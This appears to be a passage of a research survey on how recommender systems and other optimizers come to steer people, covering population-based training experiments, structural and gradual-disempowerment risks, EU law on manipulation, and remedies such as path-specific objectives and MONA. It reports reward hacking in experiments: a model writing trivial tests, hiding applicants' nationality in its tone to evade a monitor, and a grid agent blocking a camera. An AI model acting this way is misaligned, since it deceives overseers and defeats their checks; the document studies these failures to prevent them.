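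Researchers often hide incentives on purpose. For example, they keep test data away from a learner because it could improve its results by memorizing the test. Hiding an incentive doesn't forbid the behavior it would encourage, so a recommender with no revealed incentive to change its users may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues think hiding the incentive is often better than rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences fixed, because people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

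A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because the incentive is hidden from it or because the learner is too weak. To rule out weakness, Krueger and colleagues built two tests so simple that any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed.

### A wrong forecast and a dilemma with one's past self

In the first test, a learner repeatedly forecasts two random numbers and is scored on its squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. One number always has the same spread. The other is volatile, but it will be exactly zero in the next round if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for the steady number. Forecasting slightly above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error in the current round and removes the volatile number's variance from the error in the next round. Over many rounds, this lowers the total error whenever that variance is greater than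 about 0.25.

The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward in the current round by 1/2 and lowers the reward in the next round by 1. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the discount factor, the weight training gives to future rewards, to zero. A learner trained this way should therefore defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

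The learner in this test is very simple. It observes nothing, and its whole policy is one adjustable number that determines how likely it is to defect.

Krueger and colleagues first trained each learner only to do better on the current round. These learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added *population-based training*, in which many learners train side by side. After every set number of steps, called an *interval*, the algorithm ranked the learners solely by their results in the interval's last step, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varied settings such as the learning rate. This is an *outer loop*, a slower process that selects among versions of the learner while an inner loop trains each one.

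With the outer loop, learners often failed both tests. In the dilemma, they failed only when the population was large and the interval between selections was short. A larger population is more likely to include a learner that does unusually well by cooperating, and frequent selection gives more chances to copy it. The performance measure and the rewards were the same with and without the outer loop. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance measure specifies only the ends, and that the choice of learning algorithm helps determine the means.

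This is almost a pure case of what the second view describes. A policy consisting of one number can't represent its past self or the next round, yet it came to give up immediate reward for later reward. If the previous move had no effect on the reward, defectors would outscore cooperators by 1/2 in every round, and selection would fill the population with defectors. The policy passes the adaptation test only together with the selection process.

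### Why an interval of one step was enough

Part of the result arises because the outer loop has a longer horizon than the learners it selects. When Krueger and colleagues tried a different outer loop, which maximized total reward over the interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even at an interval of one step, when it compared rewards from a single round.

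The researchers suggest that selection was also exploiting a correlation between a learner's actions in successive rounds. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector earns −1/2. Cooperators therefore look better when learners are judged on any one round.

In an appendix, Krueger and colleagues work through an example with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the algorithm copies it over one of the others. In the next round the new copy earns 1/2, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2. That is the lowest score, so the algorithm overwrites the original with the new copy, which also defects. After a few more rounds under the same rules, both defectors earn −1/2 while the other three still earn 0, and the algorithm replaces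 the defectors with cooperators. Defection raises a learner's score for only one round after each switch, which is too short a time for defection to take over.

Another experiment used Q-learning with no outer loop. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. This one acted at random 10% of the time and again gave no weight to future rewards. If its previous move were a coin toss, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But it usually repeats its last move, so its estimate for each action mostly reflects rounds that followed the same action. That can make the two estimates equal. In three of five runs, the learner cooperated 80 to 90% of the time.

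The Q-learning result is more fragile than that figure suggests. Across all 30 runs, only ten learners learned to cooperate most of the time. They also needed a favorable start, with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and an initial state in which the previous move counted as cooperation. Without it, the learner always defected. Once cooperation took hold, however, it was still there after 50,000 steps. Behavior can therefore follow a delayed effect without anything in the process looking ahead, provided that the effect shows up in the rewards being compared.

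### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and the more loyal types arrive more often. The recommender, a small neural network trained only to predict which article the current user will click, puts one article in the top position. Seeing that article increases that user type's interest in its topic, whether or not they like it. If they do like it, they also become more loyal.

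The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders serving separate copies of the site. They compared plain training with population-based training that selected the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. Users drifted under both because the simulation makes them drift. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the user base changed faster, and users' interests changed both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, a site typically had only one type of user left.

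Greater drift could be a by-product of greater accuracy, since showing people what they like makes them more loyal. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Drift was lower with selection than with plain training at low accuracy, and higher only above about 60% accuracy. They take this to mean that only fairly strong recommenders can find the incentive that selection reveals.

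The drift under plain training is a side effect in this report's sense, while the extra drift under selection may count as steering. The adaptation test would also require running the same selection process on users whose interests and loyalty never change, to see whether different recommenders are selected.

The experiment shows that selection can have this effect, but it gives little evidence of how large the effect would be on a real platform. Krueger and colleagues call their site "an extremely crude representation of reality". Their results held only when the user types started out about equally common and the user base changed faster than individual interests.

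### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. They run several copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy at each step, so no learner stays to benefit from the changes it has made. In the dilemma, a learner that cooperates leaves a good position to whichever learner arrives next. This raises a rival's score and makes the cooperator less likely to be copied.

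In the two small tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of plain learners. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learner settled into cooperation.

Swapping did not work on the news site. Krueger and colleagues found that it mostly hampered learning under plain training and did not significantly change the drift under selection. Copies of the news site begin with the same users and then diverge, so a recommender that has learned to predict one audience may be wrong about the next, whereas copies of the dilemma stay interchangeable and a policy that suits one suits them all. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence one another, which would be hard to arrange on a real platform because users talk to each other.

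### Firms as an outer loop

A company that tests versions of its ranker and keeps the best one is also running an outer loop. In an A/B test, the company randomly divides some of its users into groups, gives each group a different version, and compares the results. Suppose it tests two rankers for a 13-week quarter. Both choose posts by the chance of the next click but differ in some setting, such as the weight they give to a user's most recent clicks. Version A gets 5 clicks per user every week. Version B gets 4.8 in the first week, but it gradually narrows its users' tastes, and its clicks rise by 0.1 each week.

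Both versions of the ranker optimize only for the next click. Version A would win a one-week test, the two would tie after five weeks, and B would win over the whole quarter by 70.2 clicks to 65. If B had no effect on users' tastes, it would get only 62.4 clicks and lose, so the company keeps B because of that effect. The case meets both of the previous section's conditions for steering, because the company would have chosen differently without the effect and the effect counts in B's favor.

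The managers may know that B scored higher without knowing why. In that case, if intention is defined by beliefs, neither they nor the ranker intends to narrow anyone's tastes. People who hold the second view can accept this, since they claim only that the company's choice responds to the effect. Whether the managers are to blame may depend on whether they should have investigated why B won.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) make a stronger claim about deployment in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They argue that choosing a recommender to deploy implicitly means choosing to induce specific internal states in users. That is true of any recommender, including one the company picked because it was cheap to run. The choice is steering only if the changes in users affect which version the company picks.

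Carroll and colleagues also propose a way to estimate these changes before deployment. They train a model of users on records of past behavior, use it to predict how a new recommender would shift people's preferences, and compare the result with shifts they regard as safe, such as those that would occur without the recommender. A similar model could help a company detect steering by repeating an A/B test on simulated users whose preferences stay fixed and checking whether the same version wins. The reliability of this test would depend on how accurately the model represents preference change, which is the hardest part to get right.

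### Does everything that someone selects steer?

Critics can object that this view makes steering far too common. People choose doorstops and bottle caps for what they do, so if being selected can make something an instrument of steering, these and countless other objects would seem to count.

Part of the answer is that the system steers only as a pair with the training or selection that produced it. Kenton and colleagues' rock, which happens to be the right size to block a pipe, isn't steering toward anything. If a plumber picks a rock because of its size, the plumber and the rock together pass the adaptation test, but this only means that the plumber is trying to block the pipe. The rock may also stain the pipe, but the pair isn't steering toward that, because the plumber would have picked the rock even if it left no stain.

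Selection can respond only to effects that change what the selector compares. If B's narrowing of tastes made politics angrier, but the anger never changed anyone's clicks, a company that counted clicks could not select for the anger. It might still get more anger as a side effect of the narrowing.

The effect must also show up by the time the selector measures, but the measurement itself can be short. The one-step interval in the dilemma illustrates this. Suppose the company compares clicks on a single day in week 13. Version B is then getting 6 clicks per week to A's 5, because its users have had three months to change. A short metric hides the incentive only if the effects of earlier choices haven't built up in the group being measured.

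The effect also has to benefit the version that causes it more than it benefits the other version. If the company reshuffled its users between the two versions every day, both would serve people with narrowed tastes. If those tastes raised clicks equally for both, A would win again, for the same reason that context swapping worked in the dilemma. Some effects spread between the groups even without reshuffling. If B's users start arguments that draw in A's users, clicks rise in both groups and the test shows no difference. An A/B test within one population is therefore poorly suited to selecting for the widest effects, such as a change in a country's political mood. A company that gave different versions to different countries could select for them, and so could competition between platforms with separate audiences.

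Finally, the system keeps adapting only if selection continues. Flint remarks that natural selection may explain how a tree came to exist, but it doesn't drive that particular tree to grow. Similarly, a past A/B test may explain why a company uses version B. If the company has since stopped testing and retraining, B will go on narrowing users' tastes, but when users learn to resist it, nothing will replace it with a version that narrows their tastes in another way.

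## The view that wide effects matter whether or not anything aims at them

Version B narrows its users' tastes by the same amount whether the company kept it for that effect or because it was cheap to run. People who hold the third view think this is the most important fact about B. They accept that steering and side effects differ, but they think a search for danger should start from what changes in the world and what keeps changing it, because asking what a system aims at can mislead investigators.

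### A crash that no algorithm aims at

On this view, harm depends on what changes in the world. Someone who loses their savings in a market crash is equally poor whether or not an algorithm was trying to cause the crash. Many systems acting alike can also produce a change that none of them represents.

Suppose 50 funds hold the same share, which trades at $100. Each fund has an algorithm that sells its whole holding once the price has fallen by a set amount: 10 cents for the first fund, 20 cents for the second, and so on up to $5 for the fiftieth. Each sale lowers the price by another 20 cents. Now an outside seller lowers the price by 20 cents. The first two algorithms sell, which takes the fall to 60 cents and triggers four more. Those four sales take it to $1.40 and trigger another eight. By the time all 50 have sold, the price has fallen by $10.20.

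None of the algorithms steered toward the crash. Each would have followed the same rule if its own sale had no effect on the price, and each did what its owner wanted, which was to sell after a limited fall. Inspecting the algorithms and their goals one at a time would reveal nothing wrong, because the fault is in how their rules combine. Changing one algorithm would hardly help. If one sold gradually enough to move the price by 5 cents instead of 20, the total fall would still be $10.05, whereas if all 50 did so, the fall would stop at 35 cents. The Flash Crash of 2010 is the real event that people most often compare to cascades like this one.

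Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this kind of danger *structural*. They contrast it with accidents and misuse, where the focus is on the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's carelessness or a user's malicious act. That focus presupposes that changing one agent's behavior could greatly reduce the risk, whereas on the structural view it would make almost no difference in many situations. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The railways worked as intended, but their interlocking schedules forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilize fully or not at all. Historians still debate how much the railways contributed to the war, so the example only illustrates the idea.

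Structure can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Inspecting the car could have revealed the disabled brake but not the engineers' reasons for disabling it.

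The Uber case also shows that structural risks are hard to separate from other kinds. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) warns that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The label can affect who is blamed. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, says that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. The Uber case doesn't support that inference, since the engineers were under pressure but still chose to turn off the brake.

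### Processes that carry on when their members change

The invented crash ends when nobody is left to sell, but other processes keep going and recover when someone interferes with them. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times without changing the destination. Critch calls such processes *robust* because they survive disturbances and *agent-agnostic* because it matters little who carries out which step. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote in a comment posted as tkgilbert that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain these outcomes better than particular agents do.

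Critch's main example is a story about a "production web", which he tells in several versions. In one, companies automate their managers first and stop using banks. In another, they automate their engineers first. In a third, banks automate to keep up with their clients. In every version, companies that automate less fall behind, and the automated ones increasingly trade with one another. They eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. The stories all end this way because competition keeps rewarding whoever produces faster.

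This resembles Flint's optimizing systems, which also return to their course after a disturbance, and someone could say that the economy as a whole is steering. Critch declines to treat these processes as agents because he thinks doing so would confuse more than it helps. Under the adaptation test, the loss of farmland is a side effect, even though the process that causes it is very hard to stop. Competition in the story selects for fast production, and companies would produce just as fast if doing so left the farmland intact.

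The stories are only as plausible as their assumptions. In a comment published with the essay, a reader objects that Critch assumes much of the economy will always make the most efficient change. In practice, large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object to what the companies do.

### Losing influence while every system works

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

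In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labor's share has stayed at about 60% for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI systems did most of the work, companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens, and suggest that taxes on AI profits could have the same effect.

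Short-horizon optimizers play a small part in the economy so far. Kulveit and colleagues list product recommendation and trading among the few choices that people have already handed to algorithms. These optimizers may play a larger part in culture. Kulveit and colleagues note that A/B testing and recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive, and that human creators cater to the quirks of those algorithms. In the past, ideas that badly damaged the communities that held them tended to disappear along with those communities. Ideas that AI systems create and spread among themselves would not face that limit.

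Kulveit and colleagues write that society could drift away from human interests "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". They also doubt that one institution could reliably correct another. For instance, if a government taxed automated companies and paid everyone an income, people would keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

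A skeptic can ask why AI systems that faithfully served their owners would let those owners run out of food and water. Defenders of the argument can answer that each owner might want every company to slow down, but would fall behind if only its own company did. Each would then tell its system to go ahead, and the system would obey. More obedient systems would not fix this, because the problem is that the owners failed to reach an agreement. But systems that understood where this was leading might also help their owners negotiate, and defenders need to explain why that would fail.

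*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If the economic and political disruption slowed AI development, the loss of influence might stall. This makes the scenario less certain, but it doesn't show that checking each system separately is enough.

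### Intent and effect in law

Lawmakers prohibit aims in some fields and effects in others. US commodities law prohibits *spoofing*, which it defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order is carried out. An algorithm that cancels most of its orders because prices keep moving isn't spoofing under this definition, even if the canceled orders mislead other traders.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation puts more weight on effects. Its definition of market manipulation includes orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument. Nobody has to prove a bad purpose to establish this form of manipulation, but traders have a defense if they can show that they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice.

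The difference matters for learned systems. An algorithm trained only on profit might learn to place large orders and cancel them because doing so moves the price. If no one at the firm planned or knew about this, the intent that the US rule requires would be hard to show. A European regulator could start from the misleading signals the orders sent.

The EU's rules on manipulative AI cover both aims and effects. Chapter II of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques with "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The February 2025 version of the European Commission's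 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* confirms that the distortion doesn't have to be intentional.

Aims still matter because of the word "purposefully". The Commission interprets purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. No human has to intend this. A system may learn such techniques from training data full of manipulation, or because manipulating the people who rate its answers earns it better ratings. But if the manipulative behavior is "merely incidental", the system doesn't count as using these techniques, as long as the company behind it has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

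The Commission's distinction is close to the one between Case A, where the ranker gets clicks by changing opinions, and Case B, where the ranker changes them incidentally. Neither ranker would clearly break the law, though. Showing someone a polarizing post may be ordinary persuasion, which the ban doesn't cover, and the Commission says the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly. It also requires a plausible causal link from a system's techniques to the distorted behavior and the harm. If ten feeds would each have been enough to polarize the same user, that link could be hard to establish for any one of them.

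In July 2026, the European Union amended the same article to also ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It left the ban on manipulative techniques unchanged.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to the third view. It requires very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess and reduce the systemic risks from their services, including their algorithms. These risks include actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections, whether or not anyone sought them. But each platform assesses only its own service, so if ten platforms' feeds polarize the same people, each platform could correctly report that changing its own ranking would make little difference.

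### Equal damage, different remedies

The best reply to the third view is that equal damage can require different remedies, as with the rankers in Cases A and B. In the invented market, if all 50 algorithms sell more gradually, the price falls by 35 cents instead of $10.20, because none of them is trying to lower it. If a 51st fund had bet on a crash and its algorithm had learned to start one, slower selling might only lead that algorithm to another method, so regulators would also need to find the fund. Removing that fund without changing the other 50 algorithms would leave the market just as vulnerable to the next ordinary sale.

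*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as involving many agents. It concludes that much of the response would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's economic needs are still met. Correcting a system's goals would not accomplish either of these.

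People who hold the third view can accept most of this reply. Critch describes giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing humans aside as complementary to reducing the competitive pressure between companies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe favor collective norms and institutions when no company or country can reduce a risk alone. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as evidence that countries can sometimes agree on such measures. Another comment on Critch's essay accepts that structural problems exist but argues that the biggest problems concern agency and that the essay distracts from them.

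Competition can bring back an effect that nobody aims at after someone has fixed it, so the reply is wrong on one point, its suggestion that such a fix will last. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around it. The same pressure exists in the invented market. A fund that sells faster than the others gets a better price, so unless someone enforces the slower pace, each fund has a reason to speed up again, and the crash can return without anyone wanting it.

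## Whether a short horizon removes the incentive to influence the world

Researchers have disagreed about whether a short horizon removes a system's incentive to steer toward wide effects. It seems to, because it leaves those effects out of the system's score. For example, a ranker scored on the next click gains nothing from what its users believe next year. Krueger and colleagues argued for keeping recommenders myopic, whereas Everitt and colleagues described systems that act only once and still have an incentive to influence people. A 2019 case study of YouTube even suggested that a longer horizon could remove some kinds of influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains how all of these claims can be true.

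### A person whose judgments can change

Most models of learning systems contain one fixed reward function, which scores everything the system might do. Carroll and colleagues instead include a separate reward function for each *cognitive state* a person could be in. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person judges the system, such as preferences, beliefs and moods, and the system's actions can change it. The same person can therefore give an action a high score today and a low score next month.

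Someone has to decide which of these judgments counts. A recommender that learns from clicks uses the judgment of the user at the moment of each click. If aₜ is the system's action at step t and θₜ is the person's cognitive state at that step, the total over a horizon of H steps is

R(a₀, θ₀) + R(a₁, θ₁) + … + R(a_{H−1}, θ_{H−1}).

A system can increase what Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward* by pleasing a person as they are. With a long enough horizon, it can also do so by making them easier to please.

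To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know how the person would have changed without it, so Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one that always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it alters the probabilities of the cognitive states they pass through, and there is an incentive for influence if every optimal policy does this. The do-nothing policy isn't always obvious. For a news feed, they use ordinary news as the baseline and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

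This sense of "incentive" is broader than the instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that scores well by acting at random. If its random actions happen to change the person, there is an incentive for influence, even though the change adds nothing to the score. The ranker in Case B likewise has an incentive to influence opinions in this sense, but no instrumental control incentive on them. Carroll and colleagues' results show when successful optimization will change people, but showing that the system steers toward the change requires a further step.

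### What changes with the horizon

The horizon limits which kinds of influence a system can learn. If it takes at least N steps to teach someone a difficult concept or to manipulate their preferences, a system trained with a horizon shorter than N steps can't complete either during training. A longer horizon adds possibilities without removing any. But slow changes can still build up as side effects under a short horizon.

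The horizon also affects whether influence is worth its cost. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, so showing them scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10. Seeing them turns him into a believer, after which showing more scores 100 and doing nothing scores −100. The totals are:

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
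|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 200 |

Influence is optimal once the horizon exceeds two steps. The same numbers could also describe an AI trainer that nudges a tired woman to exercise, which she resents until she has more energy. Carroll and colleagues use this second example to show that the mathematics alone doesn't determine whether the influence is good or bad.

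With a longer horizon, the score can also include later losses caused by influence. In another of their examples, clickbait gets more engagement than news at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose that a trusting user yields 12 points when shown clickbait and 10 when shown news, while a disillusioned user yields at most 4. With a horizon of one step, clickbait scores higher, 12 to 10. With two steps, starting with clickbait scores at most 16, while showing news and then clickbait scores 22.

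Carroll and colleagues distinguish two meanings of a finite horizon, a fixed deadline and a planning distance that moves forward with the system, because the same number of steps can lead to different behavior under each. The best two-step plan ends with clickbait, since nothing after the second step counts. A system with a fixed deadline follows that plan to the end, but a system that makes a new two-step plan after every step never reaches the clickbait, so it keeps showing news.

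A longer horizon discourages influence only when the influence's later effects lower the score. If clickbait left users angrier but more active, a longer horizon would increase the incentive to show it. A longer horizon may also replace one harm with another. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that gives up clickbait when its horizon grows but learns to make users addicted. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues say it remains an open question whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

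### How long is long enough?

Carroll and colleagues prove a result about long horizons for settings with finitely many possible situations, no randomness, and a person with only two cognitive states. The person starts in one state, and a particular action in some reachable situation moves them permanently to the other. If some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the change than any policy could earn without it, then for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximizes real-time reward will change the person.

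The reason is that changing the person causes a fixed loss, while the benefit grows with each further step. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he gives up his new beliefs if the system does nothing, but the arithmetic is similar. Compared with doing nothing, converting him loses 110 points on the first step and gains 90 on each later step, so the system's total is higher by the third step.

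The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, and it could be longer than any system uses. If the first step with Bob scored −10,000 instead of −100, influence would be optimal only at horizons of 113 steps or more. Many people can also change back, or come to resent what changed them, so the theorem's conditions won't always hold.

When influence reduces reward both early and late, it can be optimal only at intermediate horizons. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on down past zero. After five steps it has earned 4 points, against 5 for doing nothing. After six it leads by 10 to 6, but after sixteen it trails by 15 to 16. Lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create the incentive, and so would shortening it from 20 to 10.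 Carroll and colleagues also construct another case, which they call contrived, in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one.

### One step at a time

A system with a one-step horizon has no incentive to convert Bob to conspiracy theories, but it can still affect him if he already believes them. Showing him more conspiracy theories scores 100 and doing nothing scores −100, so the system keeps showing them and he keeps believing. This is influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, because Bob would have returned to his old views if the system had done nothing. But it isn't steering, because only his present reaction affects the score, and the system would make the same choice if the content had no effect on his beliefs.

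The disillusionment that clickbait causes is a side effect for the same reason. In Case A, however, the change in opinion increases reward within the step, so even a myopic ranker has an incentive to cause it. A short horizon therefore rules out steering toward changes that increase reward only in later steps, but not toward changes that increase it immediately, and it does not prevent side effects.

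### Is a deployed system really myopic?

Even this limited benefit depends on the system being myopic in practice, which can be hard to establish. Krueger and colleagues found that selection in an outer loop can reward delayed effects, and the choice of metric can too. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that, like YouTube's in 2016, picks one video at a time based on the predicted length of the whole session. That length depends on later videos, so the prediction already takes into account what happens after the current one.

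Retraining can turn a series of one-step choices into a longer plan. Suppose each session has two videos. Users watch a short film for 6 minutes or the first part of a serial for 5. They watch an ordinary clip for 3 minutes when it comes second, but they would watch part two of the serial for 8 if they had just seen part one. At first, the recommender always puts an ordinary clip second, so it predicts 9 minutes for a session that starts with the film and 8 for one that starts with the serial, and it chooses the film.

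If the recommender's records include a few sessions in which part two followed part one, it will learn from retraining to pick part two as the second video. In the new records, sessions that start with the serial will then last 13 minutes, so after the next retraining it will pick part one as the first video. The recommender now gives up one minute of viewing to gain five later, although it still only picks the video with the highest predicted total.

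Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle is equivalent to *policy improvement*, a standard method for finding the best long-term policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as directly optimizing the long-term metric. They suggest treating the longest horizon in the metric as the system's effective horizon. Real platforms may not reach that policy, because accurate prediction is hard, users and content change, and many platforms rearrange the final list for variety. Still, an investigator who checks only how far ahead the ranker plans could mistake a long-horizon system for a short-horizon one.

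### Cutting out a route instead of the future

A short horizon leaves out everything that happens later, including effects that nobody objects to. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose leaving out particular routes to the score instead. Their method is for parts of the world they call *delicate*, which means it is hard to say what state they should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. Examples are the market price of an asset, which it may be illegal to influence on purpose, and a person's political beliefs.

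The designers choose a default action d and estimate what the delicate variable Z would have been if the system had taken d. They then score every action as if Z had that value, so the system maximizes U[Z(d)] in the notation of the incentive test. The system can plan many steps ahead, but changing Z does not raise its score.

When the plain post is the default, the polarizing post in Case A gets no credit for changing the user's opinion, so the ranker switches to the plain post. In Case B, the polarizing post loses no credit, so the ranker keeps showing it and users still become polarized. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method removes the instrumental control incentive on the delicate variable, but they warn that a system may still change it systematically as a side effect.

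A toy world illustrates the difference between an ordinary agent and one with a path-specific objective. The agent has to finish an errand before an ice cream melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. The ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person were still in the way. If this agent sometimes acts at random and pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path. The method removes the reason to push but doesn't stop the agent from taking advantage of a change that has already happened.

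Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on the simulated news site built by Krueger and colleagues. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed recommenders to build loyalty by providing a good service. They changed the score used to select among recommenders so that a recommender gained nothing from altering its users' interests. Over 100 runs, interests still drifted, but more slowly, and the recommendations remained about as accurate. A recommender that chose articles at random also caused some drift.

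The method is therefore enough only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people encounter many competing influences. But they also describe a case in which the content a person finds most interesting also radicalizes them. No simple test can prove that a variable is stable, though one such case can show that it is not.

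A further problem is that ignoring how people change removes a reason to change them but also leaves out the objections they would have later. Carroll and colleagues show this with a closely related objective, which scores actions by the preferences a person would have had without the system. In their clickbait example, this objective favors clickbait at every step, because actions are always scored by the preferences of a user who never became disillusioned. In another example, a man wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The objective favors pushing him into it, because without the system he would have gone on wanting it.

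Such scores are hard to calculate for real users. Beyond a single step, experiments generally can't show what someone would have clicked on if some effects of earlier posts had occurred but others hadn't, so designers need a simulator or strong assumptions. They must also decide which variables are delicate.

### Replacing future rewards with approval

Myopic systems also have trouble with useful tasks that require planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to supply the planning without rewarding the system for later results. Their method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, adds an overseer's judgment to each immediate reward. In state s, the system learns to choose the action a with the highest value of

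r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or another model but must not base the estimate on what actually happens after the action.

The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in an undesired way by combining several steps that wouldn't be enough individually. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when the system takes an action, it has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards. It does have one on the current approval, so it may still gain by making a bad action look good.

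In the first MONA experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned a reward for being valid and correct, but not for thoroughness. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the test-writing step also got credit for the code's later success. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on separate tests that it hadn't written. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the separate tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and the pattern held across ten training runs of each method.

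The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The applicant's cash flow indicated the correct answer 70% of the time, and nationality always did. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to avoid these penalties, which averaged below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality.

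The ordinary model had learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's debt as very low, though her income barely exceeded her expenses, but stressed how little money an otherwise identical English teacher had left. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. The monitor seems to have contributed little to either result, because the ordinary model still hid nationality in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

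In the third experiment, an agent on a grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push both into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but they still found a horizon at which it worked well without blocking the camera.

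MONA removed both the incentive and the unwanted behavior in these experiments, but only for hacks that needed more than one step. The programming model could still cheat by writing code that returned the expected answer to each test, and a chatbot could still flatter a user within a single reply. MONA also doesn't address side effects, so a ranker trained with it would still show the polarizing post in Case B unless the overseer objected.

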